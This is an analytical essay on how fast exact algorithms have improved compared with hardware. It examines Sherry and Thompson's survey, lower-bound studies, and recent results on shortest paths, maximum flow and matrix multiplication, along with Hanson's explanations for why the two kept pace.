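They then traced the history of each problem, using more than 1,137 research papers. They considered only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer, for problems with an exact definition, such as finding the shortest path between two points. This excludes problems such as finding the parts of a photograph that might be edges. The average family contains eight algorithms and had 1.44 improvements in worst-case complexity after its first algorithm.

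This is a much better sample than a collection of success stories, because someone writing a textbook in 1975 couldn't have picked a problem based on what happened to it in 1990. Some selection bias probably remains. Textbook authors like problems with instructive algorithms, and there is little to teach about a problem if nobody has found anything better than trying every possibility. This would make progress look faster than it typically is. But textbooks also cover many basic problems that researchers solved well long ago, which would make recent progress look slower.

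The results also depend on how one divides computer science into families. Algorithm Wiki's *List:Problem Families*, part of the online database that grew out of the survey, has four entries for self-balancing trees, a way of storing data that keeps searches fast. The entries are for creating a tree, searching it, inserting an item and deleting one. Sherry and Thompson give tree creation as an example of a family that improved more slowly than hardware. If the other three did too, one slow topic counts four times. Every family also has the same weight, so sorting, which programs do constantly, counts only as much as a problem that few people need to solve.

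### From growth rates to yearly rates

For each family, Sherry and Thompson divide the number of steps the first algorithm needs at a given problem size by the number the best one needs. They convert this speed-up factor to a yearly rate over the years in which the family could have improved, ignoring any before 1940. Without this cutoff, a family that began in ancient Greece would have had more than two thousand years to improve, so its yearly rate would be close to zero however much it improved in the 20th century.

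Some problems have more than one measure of size, such as the number of points and the number of connections in a network. For these, Sherry and Thompson use the ratio typical of research papers, such as five connections per point. For a matrix, n is the number of entries, so a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has n = 1 million. In three families, the formulas for the early and late algorithms were too different to compare, which leaves 110 families with a yearly rate.

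The survey counts a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement. If the number of steps falls from 2^(2n) to 2^n, the new algorithm is 2^1,000,000,000 times faster at n = 1 billion, but no computer could ever finish running either one.

The rule is sensible at that size, but it misses real progress on small problems. If a new algorithm takes 1.3^n steps instead of 2^n, a computer running a billion steps per second would solve a problem of size n = 100 in about four minutes instead of 40 trillion years. The smallest size in the survey is 1,000, where neither algorithm could finish in a practical amount of time, so gains like this don't appear in its results.

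### How many families beat hardware?

| Problem size (n) | Median yearly rate | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Most families fall into two clusters. Just under half show little or no improvement, even for large problems. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, so their best algorithms became more than 11 times as fast each year on average. These families went from exponential to polynomial time, in which the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem size, n.

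One of the transformed families is the search for optimal binary search trees, which arrange items so that the most frequently requested ones are quickest to reach. Trying every arrangement takes exponential time. According to Sherry and Thompson, researchers reduced this to cubic time and then to O(n log n), both in 1971, and no exact algorithm has improved on that since.

With such extreme cases in the sample, the mean would be useless. For example, going from 2^n steps to n steps at n = 1 million gives a speed-up factor with about 301,000 digits. The median and the shares are more informative.

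The hardware figures come from SPECInt, a set of test programs that measures processor speed on mostly whole-number work. Sherry and Thompson use its average growth from 1978 to 2017, as compiled by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson. In their earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson put the total improvement since 1978 at a factor of 50,000. Over 39 years, that is about 32 percent a year (50,000^(1/39) - 1).

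The survey's actual hardware baseline may be somewhat higher than 32 percent a year, because its median family overtakes hardware only at n = 1.06 trillion. If a family's gain is a fixed power of n and comes to 28 percent a year at n = 1 billion, it would reach 32 percent at about n = 13 billion.

The two averages also cover different periods. The hardware average starts in 1978, while the average for an algorithm family starts with its first published algorithm, which may date from the 1950s. We therefore can't use the survey to determine whether algorithms or hardware improved faster in any particular decade.

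The survey's results depend so much on n because a better growth rate gives a larger speed-up on larger inputs. If a family goes from n² steps to n steps, it becomes n times faster. Spread over 50 years, that is 15 percent a year at n = 1 thousand, 32 percent at 1 million and 51 percent at 1 billion. The same discovery can therefore amount to slower, equal or faster progress than hardware made, depending only on input size. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson report a speed-up of 15 at n = 100 and about 4 million at n = 100 million.

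No single input size is right for every problem. A biologist may search a genome with billions of letters, but a delivery route rarely has a thousand stops. The largest size also exaggerates progress in many families, because the old algorithm could never have run on inputs that large. At a billion steps per second, a cubic algorithm would need 32 billion years for n = 1 billion. Replacing it with a quadratic algorithm, which would need 32 years, counts as a billion-fold improvement.

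Memory is a further obstacle. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, studied how much working memory the algorithms in the survey need. In 12 percent of families, even the algorithm that uses the least memory needs an amount that grows at least as fast as n². At that rate, a problem of size 64,000 fills 32 gigabytes, and one of size 1 million needs about 8,000 gigabytes. For these families, the results at 1 million and 1 billion are for calculations that few people could run.

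Slightly different versions of the results are in circulation:

| | Earlier draft | Published survey |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm families | 128 | 113 |
| Improved by more than 1,000% a year | 13% | 14% |
| Beat hardware at n = 1 thousand | 17% | 18% |
| Beat hardware at n = 1 million | 30% | 30% |
| Beat hardware at n = 1 billion | 45% | 43% |
| Median overtakes hardware at | 1.23 trillion | 1.06 trillion |

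The abstract of *Keynote Talk*, a lecture about the survey, combines the published version's 113 families with the draft's figures of 13 and 45 percent. Follow-up studies use 118 families because the team later resolved some ambiguous classifications. Regrouping the families hardly changed the results, which is reassuring, but all of these versions come from one team and largely the same data.

### A family that finished in five years

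The maximum-subarray problem shows how misleading a yearly average can be. The task is to take a list of numbers, some of them negative, and find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. In the list 3, -5, 4, -1, 2, -6, 1, the best run is 4, -1, 2, which adds up to 5.

Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977, and researchers soon found four increasingly fast ways to solve it:

- Brute force goes through every possible run and adds up its numbers from scratch.
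- A quadratic method gets the sum of each run by adding one number to the sum of the next shorter run.
- Michael Shamos's method splits the list in half. The best run is in the left half, in the right half or across the middle, and the method treats each half in the same way.
- Kadane's algorithm goes through the list once. At each number it works out the best sum of a run that ends there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the previous best. In the example these sums are 3, -2, 4, 3, 5, -1 and 1, and the largest is 5.

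Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)* gives the dates and growth rates, from which the step counts follow:

| Method | Year | Growth | Steps at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1977 | n³ | 10^18 |
| Quadratic method | 1977 | n² | 10^12 |
| Shamos | 1978 | n log n | 2 × 10^7 |
| Kadane | 1982 | n | 10^6 |

The total speed-up is 10^18 / 10^6 = 10^12, or one trillion. From 1977 to 2019, the last year for which Sherry and Thompson give results, this averages

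(10^12)^(1/42) - 1 = 93 percent a year

The average of 93 percent a year is almost three times the hardware rate of 32 percent, but all of the improvement came in the first five years, when the speed-up averaged a factor of about 250 a year. There was no further speed-up in the next 37 years. The entries on Algorithm Wiki after Kadane's are either no faster or parallel algorithms, which the survey doesn't count. No ordinary algorithm can do better than linear growth on this problem, because it has to read the whole list.

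The average falls each year only because time passes. By 2026 it has fallen to 76 percent. It will stay above 32 percent until about 2076, even though nobody will ever improve the growth rate again.

In a typical fast-improving family, the algorithm improved greatly a few times and otherwise not at all. Gordon's phrase "year-on-year improvements" was therefore misleading when he wrote, in MIT's account of the survey, that 43 percent of families had improvements of this kind at least as large as those from Moore's law. A company that bought a new computer every three years could rely on some improvement each time, but no better maximum-subarray algorithm appeared after 1982.

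The average rate of progress also depends on the starting point. The brute-force and quadratic methods both date from 1977, so half of the doublings came from replacing a method that was obsolete almost immediately. If the calculation starts with the quadratic method, the average to 2019 is 39 percent a year. Many families in the survey start with brute force, which in some of them may never have been a serious option. Counting from brute force makes progress look faster than it was for people who needed to solve the problem.

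The date of the last improvement doesn't affect the average. Kadane's algorithm may well be older than 1982, since *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Sub-Array Problem* (2023) begins its history in the late 1970s. In that case, the family's last improvement came even sooner, but the yearly rate would be the same.

### Progress peaked in the 1970s

Progress on these families peaked in the 1970s, when researchers created 23 new ones and improved 34 percent of those that already existed. Both numbers were lower in every later decade, so in each of those decades, more than 66 percent of the known families did not improve.

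Progress has also stopped in some families outside the half that showed little or no progress. Optimal binary search trees and maximum subarray are both among the families that improved faster than hardware, but neither has improved for more than 40 years. The survey's headline figures don't include how many families have gone 20 or 40 years without an improvement, which would be a better measure of the current pace than an average since 1940.

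Sherry and Thompson report how often families moved from one growth rate to another. For each year from 1940 to 2019, they divided the number of families that made a given move by the number that could have made it, then averaged the results. A cubic family had a 1.55 percent chance per year of becoming quadratic, and a quadratic family had a 0.5 percent chance of becoming linear. If those chances stayed constant, 46 percent of cubic families would become quadratic within 40 years, and 18 percent of quadratic families would become linear. Today's chances are probably lower, because the 1970s raised the averages.

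Progress slowed in some families because they had reached a proven limit. In others, researchers may have found the easy improvements first. Sherry and Thompson also suggest that approximate algorithms drew researchers away from exact ones, though they note that slow progress on exact algorithms could equally have pushed researchers towards approximation. Work on other kinds of algorithm continued. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress in parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s and that approximation algorithms are still growing in importance.

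### Do constant factors spoil the results?

The survey ignores constant factors. If algorithms with better growth rates usually needed far more work per step, its results would exaggerate progress.

Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting steps. Only 11 percent of the papers in their database give the number of steps the algorithm takes, so for most algorithms they worked it out from the pseudocode, a simplified description of the program. For example, counting sort's running time grows in proportion to n, but its pseudocode has four loops of length n, so it needs 4n steps. They obtained counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of families.

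Including constant factors barely changed the speed-ups at n = 1 million. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants even shrank by 28 percent on average, though this is negligible next to the speed-up from that change.

This is good evidence that constants don't distort the overall results, at least for large problems. The evidence is weaker for the 35 percent of families without counts. Sherry and Thompson point out that complicated algorithms may have large constants and also be hard to count, so the missing families could be the ones with the largest constants.

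Sherry and Thompson give the example of matrix multiplication. The method taught in schools needs about N³ multiplications to multiply two N × N matrices. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.376. For N = 1,000, the survey's formula would give a speed-up of 1,000^0.624, or about 74. But the algorithm's constant factor is so large that, as far as they know, nobody has ever implemented it or its successors.

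The problem also affects other families that use matrix multiplication as a step. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. For a version in which all connections have the same length, Li and colleagues show only one exact algorithm faster than cubic time, and it depends on fast matrix multiplication.

Ignoring constants also hides progress. If somebody makes an algorithm ten times faster without changing its growth rate, the survey counts no improvement. Many of the gains in linear programming solvers, such as those from handling zeros more efficiently, may be of this kind. The check provides little evidence about such gains, because it tests whether better growth rates came with larger constants.

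### What the survey leaves out

Of the survey's omissions, leaving out approximation algorithms has the largest effect on individual families. The travelling-salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Every known exact algorithm takes at least exponential time, but Li and colleagues cite a cubic-time algorithm whose route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. They say it can handle 100,000 stops in minutes.

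Few families benefit this much. Li and colleagues found approximation algorithms for 40 percent of the 118 problems they looked at. Only about 20 percent of all the problems had ever gained a significantly better growth rate from approximation. When they compared the best approximate algorithm with the best exact one and converted the difference to a yearly rate, 85 to 90 percent of problems showed no noticeable speed-up. The share with a noticeable speed-up is below 20 percent partly because exact algorithms sometimes caught up later.

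Leaving out approximation therefore makes progress look slower than it was, but mostly in a minority of families. Approximation brings the largest gains on problems whose only exact algorithms still take exponential time, and these are the problems where the survey is most likely to show no progress. Between a quarter and a third of the hardest problems have approximate algorithms that run in polynomial time. But on large problems, around 15 percent of the approximation algorithms that Li and colleagues studied can be off by more than 10, or by more than a factor of 10, so not all of this progress is useful.

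Parallel algorithms are more common. Li and colleagues cite a study by Damian Tontici, who found at least one for more than half of the problems he examined. Typical speed-ups are 10- to 100-fold on a personal computer and about a million-fold on a supercomputer. Algorithm Wiki's *Research*, which summarises Tontici's thesis, adds that more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones since the 1980s. Counting these would make recent decades look much less stagnant. However, a parallel algorithm usually divides the same work among more processors, so much of the gain depends on having more hardware. Leaving most of these improvements out is defensible when measuring how much algorithms improved on fixed hardware.

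Including memory use, by contrast, would make stagnation look more common. Rome and colleagues found that in nearly 80 percent of families, nobody had improved the growth of memory use since the first algorithm. Where it did improve, the gains outpaced those in the speed of computer memory, which rose by about 3 percent a year after 2000. The 80 percent is partly explained by a lack of room for improvement, since many early algorithms already used very little memory. A lack of interest may also have contributed, as only 14 percent of the papers analysed memory use.

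The survey can also overstate progress by ignoring memory, because an algorithm that takes fewer steps may need more space. Shamos's maximum-subarray method was faster than the earlier ones, but needed slightly more memory than the one that used the least. Kadane's algorithm then removed this trade-off. Rome and colleagues found that 17 percent of families still have a trade-off between speed and memory. Counting steps also misses the time spent waiting for data, which on modern machines can exceed the time spent calculating.

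The survey's focus on the worst case probably hides the most progress in the showcase domains. Under the survey's rules, clause learning and later advances in SAT solving count as no effective improvement, because the worst case for SAT is still exponential. Similarly, Sherry and Thompson describe the travelling-salesman problem as often infeasible to solve exactly for 100 cities, which is true if one relies on worst-case guarantees. But Li and colleagues mention an instance with 85,900 stops that researchers solved exactly, using 136 years of processor time and an analysis tailored to that instance.

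Worst-case analysis can also make progress look faster than it was in practice. Under the survey's rules, replacing the simplex method with Khachiyan's algorithm would count as a transformation that no amount of hardware could match, but people solving linear programs kept using simplex.

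## Have the algorithms that stopped improving reached their limit?

An algorithm family can go decades without improving because no better algorithm exists, because people have searched and failed to find one, or because hardly anyone has searched. Sherry and Thompson's survey doesn't distinguish these cases, since it records only when a family improved. Liu (2021) tried to determine how many of the survey's families could not be improved further in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*. According to her MIT thesis, which Thompson supervised, only 7 percent of families improved in the 2010s, down from about a third in the 1970s.

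### Proving that no better algorithm exists

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm for a problem, including any not yet invented, needs at least a certain number of steps. The simplest proofs rely on the need to read the input. Suppose a program finds the largest of n numbers but skips one of them. If someone raised the skipped number above all the others, the program would still give its old answer and be wrong. Every correct algorithm therefore takes at least n steps. Binary search can take fewer than n steps only because the list it searches is already sorted.

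Sorting a long list of n items by comparisons takes more than n steps. Three items can be in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 different orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so two comparisons have at most four combinations of outcomes, and at least two of the six orders must share a combination. The program can't distinguish these orders, so it gets at least one of them wrong unless it makes a third comparison.

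In general, n items have n! = n × (n - 1) × ... × 1 orders, and k comparisons have at most 2^k combinations of outcomes. A correct program therefore needs

2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!)

At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so log₂(n!) is at least (n/2) × log₂(n/2), which grows in proportion to n log n. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, which takes O(n log n) comparisons. It is therefore asymptotically optimal, meaning no algorithm of this kind can have a better growth rate.

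For sorting by comparisons, even the constant factor can barely improve. With 1,000 items, the formula gives a minimum of 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort never needs more than 8,977, so no future method can reduce merge sort's worst case by more than 5 percent. With a billion items, the possible saving is below 2 percent.

The proof covers only algorithms that learn about the items by comparing them. Counting sort instead uses each item's value as a position in a table, and sorts whole numbers from a limited range in O(n) steps. Every lower bound assumes a particular problem and set of allowed operations, and people can sometimes get around it by changing either.

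### How many families are optimal?

Liu searched the literature for the best lower bound for each of the 113 families, then divided the growth rate of the best known algorithm by that bound. If the algorithm takes n log n steps and the bound is n, the gap is log n, or about 20 at n = 1 million. Her results were:

| Gap between best algorithm and lower bound | Share of families |
|---|---|
| None, apart from constant factors | 64% |
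| Grows more slowly than n | 15% |
| Grows at least as fast as n | 21% |

The abstract of Thompson's talk, *Algorithm Improvement*, gives the optimal share as "nearly two-thirds", while Liu's abstract describes "over three-quarters" of the problems as very close to optimal. The figures are consistent because Thompson counts only the 64 percent, and Liu adds the 15 percent with smaller gaps.

"Very close" is too strong for some of that 15 percent. A gap of √n would qualify, which is a factor of 1,000 when n is 1 million. Matrix multiplication also belongs in this group by Liu's definitions. If n is the number of entries, the 1990 algorithm takes about n^1.19 steps and the lower bound is n, so the gap for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is a factor of about 13.

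The 64 percent also includes two very different kinds of problem. In 50 of the optimal families, the algorithm and the lower bound are both polynomial. Of these, 32 have linear algorithms, which must be optimal because any algorithm has to read the input. Another 12 take n log n steps, as sorting does, and 6 take n².

The survey also has 22 families whose best algorithms and lower bounds Liu classes as exponential. Most are NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial algorithm exists for these problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Liu counts the bounds for NP-hard problems as tight, but P ≠ NP doesn't rule out a much better exponential algorithm, such as one that takes 1.3^n steps instead of 2^n. "Optimal" is therefore a much weaker claim for the travelling-salesman problem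 than for sorting. If all 22 are among the roughly 72 families that Liu counts as optimal, about 50 of the other 91, or 55 percent, are optimal.

Only four families could still move between Liu's broadest categories, for example from exponential to polynomial time. Factoring has one of the largest gaps. The only lower bound she lists for it is the time needed to read the number, so no one has proved that factoring must be much slower than multiplication. For linear programming, she also lists only the time needed to read the input, so neither of these standard examples is known to be near its limit.

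Liu warns that textbook problems are probably better studied than most, so the share of optimal algorithms across computer science may be lower.

### Limits that depend on a conjecture

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. KITTEN becomes SITTING in three edits: replace K with S, replace E with I, and add G. Biologists use the same idea to compare DNA sequences.

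The standard method fills in a table with a row for each letter of one string and a column for each letter of the other. Each cell holds the edit distance between the parts of the two strings up to that point, and the program computes it from three neighbouring cells. Two strings of a million letters each need a table of 10^12 cells. Vintsyuk published a quadratic algorithm in 1968, and the only notable improvement since then was a small one by Masek and Paterson in 1980.

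In 2015 two teams found a reason for this by showing that a much faster algorithm would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH says roughly that no algorithm can solve SAT with a worst-case running time that grows much more slowly than 2^n. Künnemann's *Tight(er) Bounds for Similarity Measures, Smoothed Approximation and Broadcasting* presents this result and similar ones for other ways to compare sequences.

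In outline, the proof starts from a SAT formula with n variables and divides the variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible assignments. It encodes each list of assignments as a string, so that the edit distance between the two strings shows whether some pair of assignments satisfies the whole formula. The strings have about 2^(n/2) letters, so the quadratic algorithm takes about (2^(n/2))² = 2^n steps, which is no better than trying every assignment. But if someone could compute the edit distance of strings of length L in L^1.9 steps, SAT would take about 2^(0.95n), or 1.93^n, steps, and SETH would be false.

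This conditional lower bound doesn't prove that edit distance has reached its limit, but it makes the long standstill stronger evidence of one. A much faster algorithm for edit distance would also be a breakthrough on the worst case of SAT, so the failure of SAT researchers to find such a breakthrough is evidence too. The progress of practical SAT solvers doesn't count against SETH, which is about the hardest formulas.

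About 15 percent of Liu's lower bounds depend on SETH or P ≠ NP, including every bound after the 2000s. SETH is the riskier assumption because it implies P ≠ NP and could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

Conditional bounds have also inspired efficient algorithms for variants of the original problems, as described in Backurs's MIT thesis on such bounds (2018). Edit distance, for instance, is much easier to compute if the strings are known to be similar. If two strings of a million letters differ by at most 1,000 edits, the program only needs the cells within 1,000 places of the table's diagonal, which is about 2 billion cells instead of a trillion.

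### Maximum flow

Algorithms for some textbook problems improved after long standstills. One is the maximum-flow problem, which is to find how much can travel through a network, such as a system of pipes, when each connection has a limited capacity. Many other problems reduce to it, including matching workers to jobs.

By 1998 the best algorithms took about m^1.5 steps on sparse networks, where m is the number of connections. For general capacities, that exponent stayed the same until 2021, when several teams lowered it by 1/58. With a million connections, the theoretical speedup is only 27 percent. Progress on minimum-cost flow, in which each connection has a price as well as a capacity, had also stalled for two decades before an algorithm from 2008 improved on earlier ones.

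Then Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, solved both problems in m^(1+o(1)) steps. Their algorithm improves a flow by repeatedly sending more of it around a cycle in the network. Finding a good cycle from scratch each time would be too slow, but the network changes little between improvements, so the algorithm keeps a collection of spanning trees and rebuilds only the parts that need updating. It makes random choices, which *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2023) eliminated.

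In theory, going from m^1.5 to m steps would be a 1,000-fold speed-up for a million connections. Spread over the 24 years from 1998, that is 33 percent a year, about the same as the survey's rate for hardware.

But the o(1) in the exponent stands for an extra factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of m and can still be huge at practical sizes. One such factor, exp((ln m)^(7/8)), is about 21,000 at m = 1 million, which would turn the 1,000-fold speed-up into a 21-fold slowdown. An algorithm with this factor would overtake the old one only at about 10^111 connections. Nobody seems to use the 2022 algorithm in practice.

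This result also reveals a problem with Liu's data. She lists a lower bound of n² for maximum flow, conditional on SETH. If n is the size of the input, as it is elsewhere in her thesis, that bound and the 2022 algorithm can't both be right unless SETH is false. The bound probably applies to a harder version of the problem. Her bound for the longest common subsequence of two strings, on the other hand, is too low. She lists only the trivial one, although Künnemann's quadratic bound covers that problem too. A few such errors would not change the overall picture much.

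### Shortest paths

Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959, finds the shortest distance from one place to every other place in a network. With a data structure from the 1980s, it takes O(m + n log n) steps for n places and m roads. For almost four decades, no algorithm that only adds and compares lengths improved on this for one-way roads whose lengths can be any non-negative real numbers.

The sorting bound applies to a harder problem than finding shortest distances, although many researchers thought it made improving on Dijkstra's algorithm impossible. The algorithm always handles the nearest unfinished place next, so it ends up sorting the places by distance, but only the distances themselves are needed. *Uniform Guarded Bootstrapping for Topology-Sensitive Directed Shortest Paths* (2026) illustrates the difference with a network in which a separate road runs from the start to each place. The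 distances are then the lengths of the roads, which the input already contains, but putting the places in order would still require sorting.

Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, reduced the time to O(m log^(2/3) n). Dijkstra's algorithm has to find the nearest place on a frontier that may contain a large share of the network. The new algorithm shrinks the frontier first. It extends every route from the frontier by k roads without sorting anything, which settles all places whose shortest routes need at most k more roads. It then keeps only the frontier places whose routes lead to at least k places. There are few of these, and the algorithm handles them recursively, within narrower and narrower ranges of distance.

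For 10 million places, log₂ n is about 23, and the new formula replaces it with 23^(2/3), or about 8. The speed-up would be less than threefold even if each step took no longer than before. Spread over 38 years, that is under 3 percent a year. The algorithm extends each route by k roads before it shrinks the frontier. The theory sets k to the cube root of log₂ n, rounded down, which is only 2 at this size.

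In *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025) tested their own C++ version of the algorithm on random networks, grids and US road maps. Dijkstra's algorithm was generally three to four times faster. On the largest random networks, with about 34 million places, it took 22 seconds and the new algorithm took 84. Castro and colleagues estimate that the new algorithm would be faster only on networks with vastly more than 10^67 places. This estimate is very sensitive to how much longer each step of the new algorithm takes than a step of Dijkstra's. If each step took only twice as long, the new algorithm would be faster from 256 places on. If each took five times as long, the network would need about 4 × 10^37 places.

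Theoretical progress has continued quickly since the barrier fell. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Roditty and Kadria, 2026) reports that four members of the 2025 team have lowered the bound for one-way roads to O(m √(log n × log log n)) on sparse networks. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound is lower than the 2025 one only for networks of more than about 10^296 places. Roditty and Kadria's own algorithm, for two-way roads, improves on an earlier bound by about 20 percent on paper at 10 million places.

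*Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs* (Grishin and Zabokritskiy, 2026) gives an algorithm that improves the worst-case complexity but will never be faster in practice. It switches to its faster method only if the number of places is so large that writing it in binary takes more than 2^8211 digits. Otherwise it runs Dijkstra's algorithm.

### Small matrix products

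In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that reduced this to 48 for matrices of complex numbers, 56 years after Strassen's result. The system uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program, in this case one that searches for ways to multiply matrices, and scores each version with an automatic test.

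The 56 years need some qualification, because people already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications but couldn't apply them recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method can be used recursively, but its complex numbers make it unattractive for real matrices, since one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed this drawback within weeks.

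Saving one multiplication in 49 is a gain of about 2 percent. A program that applied the method at all six levels of a 4,096 by 4,096 product would need 12 percent fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method, but this count ignores additions, which also take time. Nobody seems to use the new method in practice, and it wouldn't count as progress in the survey, because older methods have better growth rates. People don't use those methods either, because their constants are so large. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how researchers used the system to lower the best growth rate again, but large constants limit the practical value of that result too.

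AlphaEvolve's results on other sizes are better evidence of why progress stops. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes and beat it by 1 to 5 percent for 14. For example, multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 one now takes 63 multiplications instead of 66. Since a single system improved about a quarter of the sizes, a lack of effort had probably held back progress on at least some of them. For 3 × 3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the 1976 record of 23, and nobody knows whether 22 is possible. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices as an open problem and describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum.

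### What a standstill means for the sceptic

Liu's results are a good reply to sceptics who cite stagnant algorithm families as evidence that researchers have run out of ideas. Nobody can improve the growth rate of merge sort, so its lack of improvement should not count as a failure.

It isn't clear how much of the stagnation this explains, because optimal families aren't always stagnant. Maximum subarray, for instance, is optimal because it improved so much. Liu doesn't report how many families are both optimal and stagnant. If half of all families are stagnant and 64 percent are optimal, the overlap could be anywhere from 14 to 50 percent of all families.

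If the sceptic's claim is about how much faster programs will get, why an algorithm stopped improving matters much less. A company that sorts a billion records gets no more speed from better growth rates, whether a theorem rules them out or nobody has found them. Optimality even makes the sceptic's forecast safer, since a family that stalled before reaching its limit might still improve. On Liu's figures, at most 36 percent of the families can still improve their growth rate, apart from the NP-hard ones. The others can get faster only through smaller constants, parallel or approximate methods, better hardware, or a change in the problem.

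The recent breakthroughs show that algorithms for a problem can go decades without improving even though they haven't reached their limit. However, none of the three has made a noticeable difference to users so far. They are also famous because they ended long standstills, so they can't show how often stagnant families start to improve again.

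## Does algorithmic progress typically match hardware progress?

Hanson makes the optimists' boldest claim, that algorithms typically improve about as fast as hardware. He spent most of his 2013 post trying to explain this match, which he found odd because the two are developed so differently. Huge companies with internal research departments and large economies of scale make hardware. He described algorithms as the work of many small artisans who watch and copy each other and mostly stick to one problem area.

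### Hanson's examples

Besides the production-planning model, Hanson quoted two comparisons from scientific computing. Over 25 years, faster machines sped up solving sparse linear systems (sets of equations in which most coefficients are zero) by a factor of 10^4, and better software by a factor of 10^6. Over 30 years, hardware sped up N-body simulations, which follow objects such as stars as they attract each other, by a factor of 10^7, and software by a factor of 10^10.

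Software improved 1.5 times as much as hardware, measured in doublings, for both sparse systems and the production-planning model, and 1.4 times as much for N-body simulations. All three ratios are within Hanson's factor of two. The ratio for the physics report's simulations of model spin systems is outside it, at 2.3.

Hanson's claim isn't independent of Grace's. He had seen an early draft of Grace's report and quoted its findings on chess, Go and physics.

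### Why algorithms might keep pace

Hanson considered four explanations. Digital technologies might grow faster because people can reason about them formally, but he pointed out that many of them don't grow nearly as fast. Both groups might benefit from better software tools, though tools seldom get much credit in accounts of either field. Better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible. Chip designers do use software to lay out circuits, but Hanson hadn't heard hardware progress explained this way.

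Hanson favored the fourth explanation, that faster machines let researchers try more ideas. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on slow computers. Solver development fits this explanation well. Bixby's test of twelve CPLEX versions could have taken up to 21.6 years on a single processor, and would have been impractical on the machines of 1988, which were around 1,600 times slower. If Hanson is right, governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because better algorithms will follow anyway, though a little later.

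Hanson later added that people may already know better algorithms that aren't worth using on small machines. An algorithm that scales well can have a large initial overhead, so programmers may switch to it only once their problems are large enough.

In the SAT tests by Fichte and colleagues, the benefit of some techniques depended on the hardware. On the 1999 machine, Knuth's DPLL solver finished 6 of the 200 instances by itself and 4 with a preprocessor that simplified the formulas first. On the 2019 machine, it finished 4 by itself and 45 with the preprocessor. MapleSat19 also beat the 2008 version of MiniSat by 195 instances to 178 on the new machine, but lost by 77 to 84 on the old one. The old machine did less computation in 15 minutes, so techniques that need a lot of computation at the start had less chance to save time later. Memory capacity probably doesn't explain the differences,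 because every run had a limit of 512 megabytes.

Hanson's addition can even produce rough parity without any new discoveries. Suppose a linear algorithm has replaced a quadratic one, and people always solve the largest problem they can finish overnight. If machines become 1,000 times faster, the linear algorithm can handle problems 1,000 times as large. Its advantage over the quadratic one is n²/n = n, so that grows by a factor of 1,000 as well, exactly as much as hardware speed. In general, after an improvement from n^a to n^b steps, the advantage gains

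a/b - 1 doublings for each doubling of hardware speed

This gives 1 for going from quadratic to linear, 0.5 for cubic to quadratic, and 2 for cubic to linear, all within Hanson's factor of two. A small improvement, such as from n^3 to n^2.8, gives only 0.07. The effect appears when people compare algorithms on problems of today's size, as Bixby did with a production-planning model far too large to solve in 1988. It doesn't affect Sherry and Thompson's rates, because they keep n fixed.

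Whether anyone can use a known algorithm can depend on the hardware available. Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with nearly 20 million constraints that appeared in January 2008. The simplex method couldn't solve it, and barrier methods needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. In April 2009 Christian Bliek solved it by keeping data outside the main memory. Each step took 56 hours and the whole run took 139 days. Newer software on a later machine with ample memory solved it in 16.5 hours.

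Koch and colleagues see a regular pattern in integer programming. When a previously unsolvable instance is solved, it is almost always because of better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both make solving it faster until it counts as easy, after which any further gains come mostly from hardware. Benchmarks contain many instances in the middle stage, which make algorithmic and hardware progress look well matched.

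A third factor might also set the pace for both hardware and algorithms, such as how fast researchers communicate or how fast firms adopt new technology. But a factor like that should affect other technologies too. Hanson himself noted that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, or 41 percent a year, and doubted that any other widely useful thing had come close. A factor specific to computing would avoid this objection, but it would have to affect chip makers and small groups of algorithm designers about equally.

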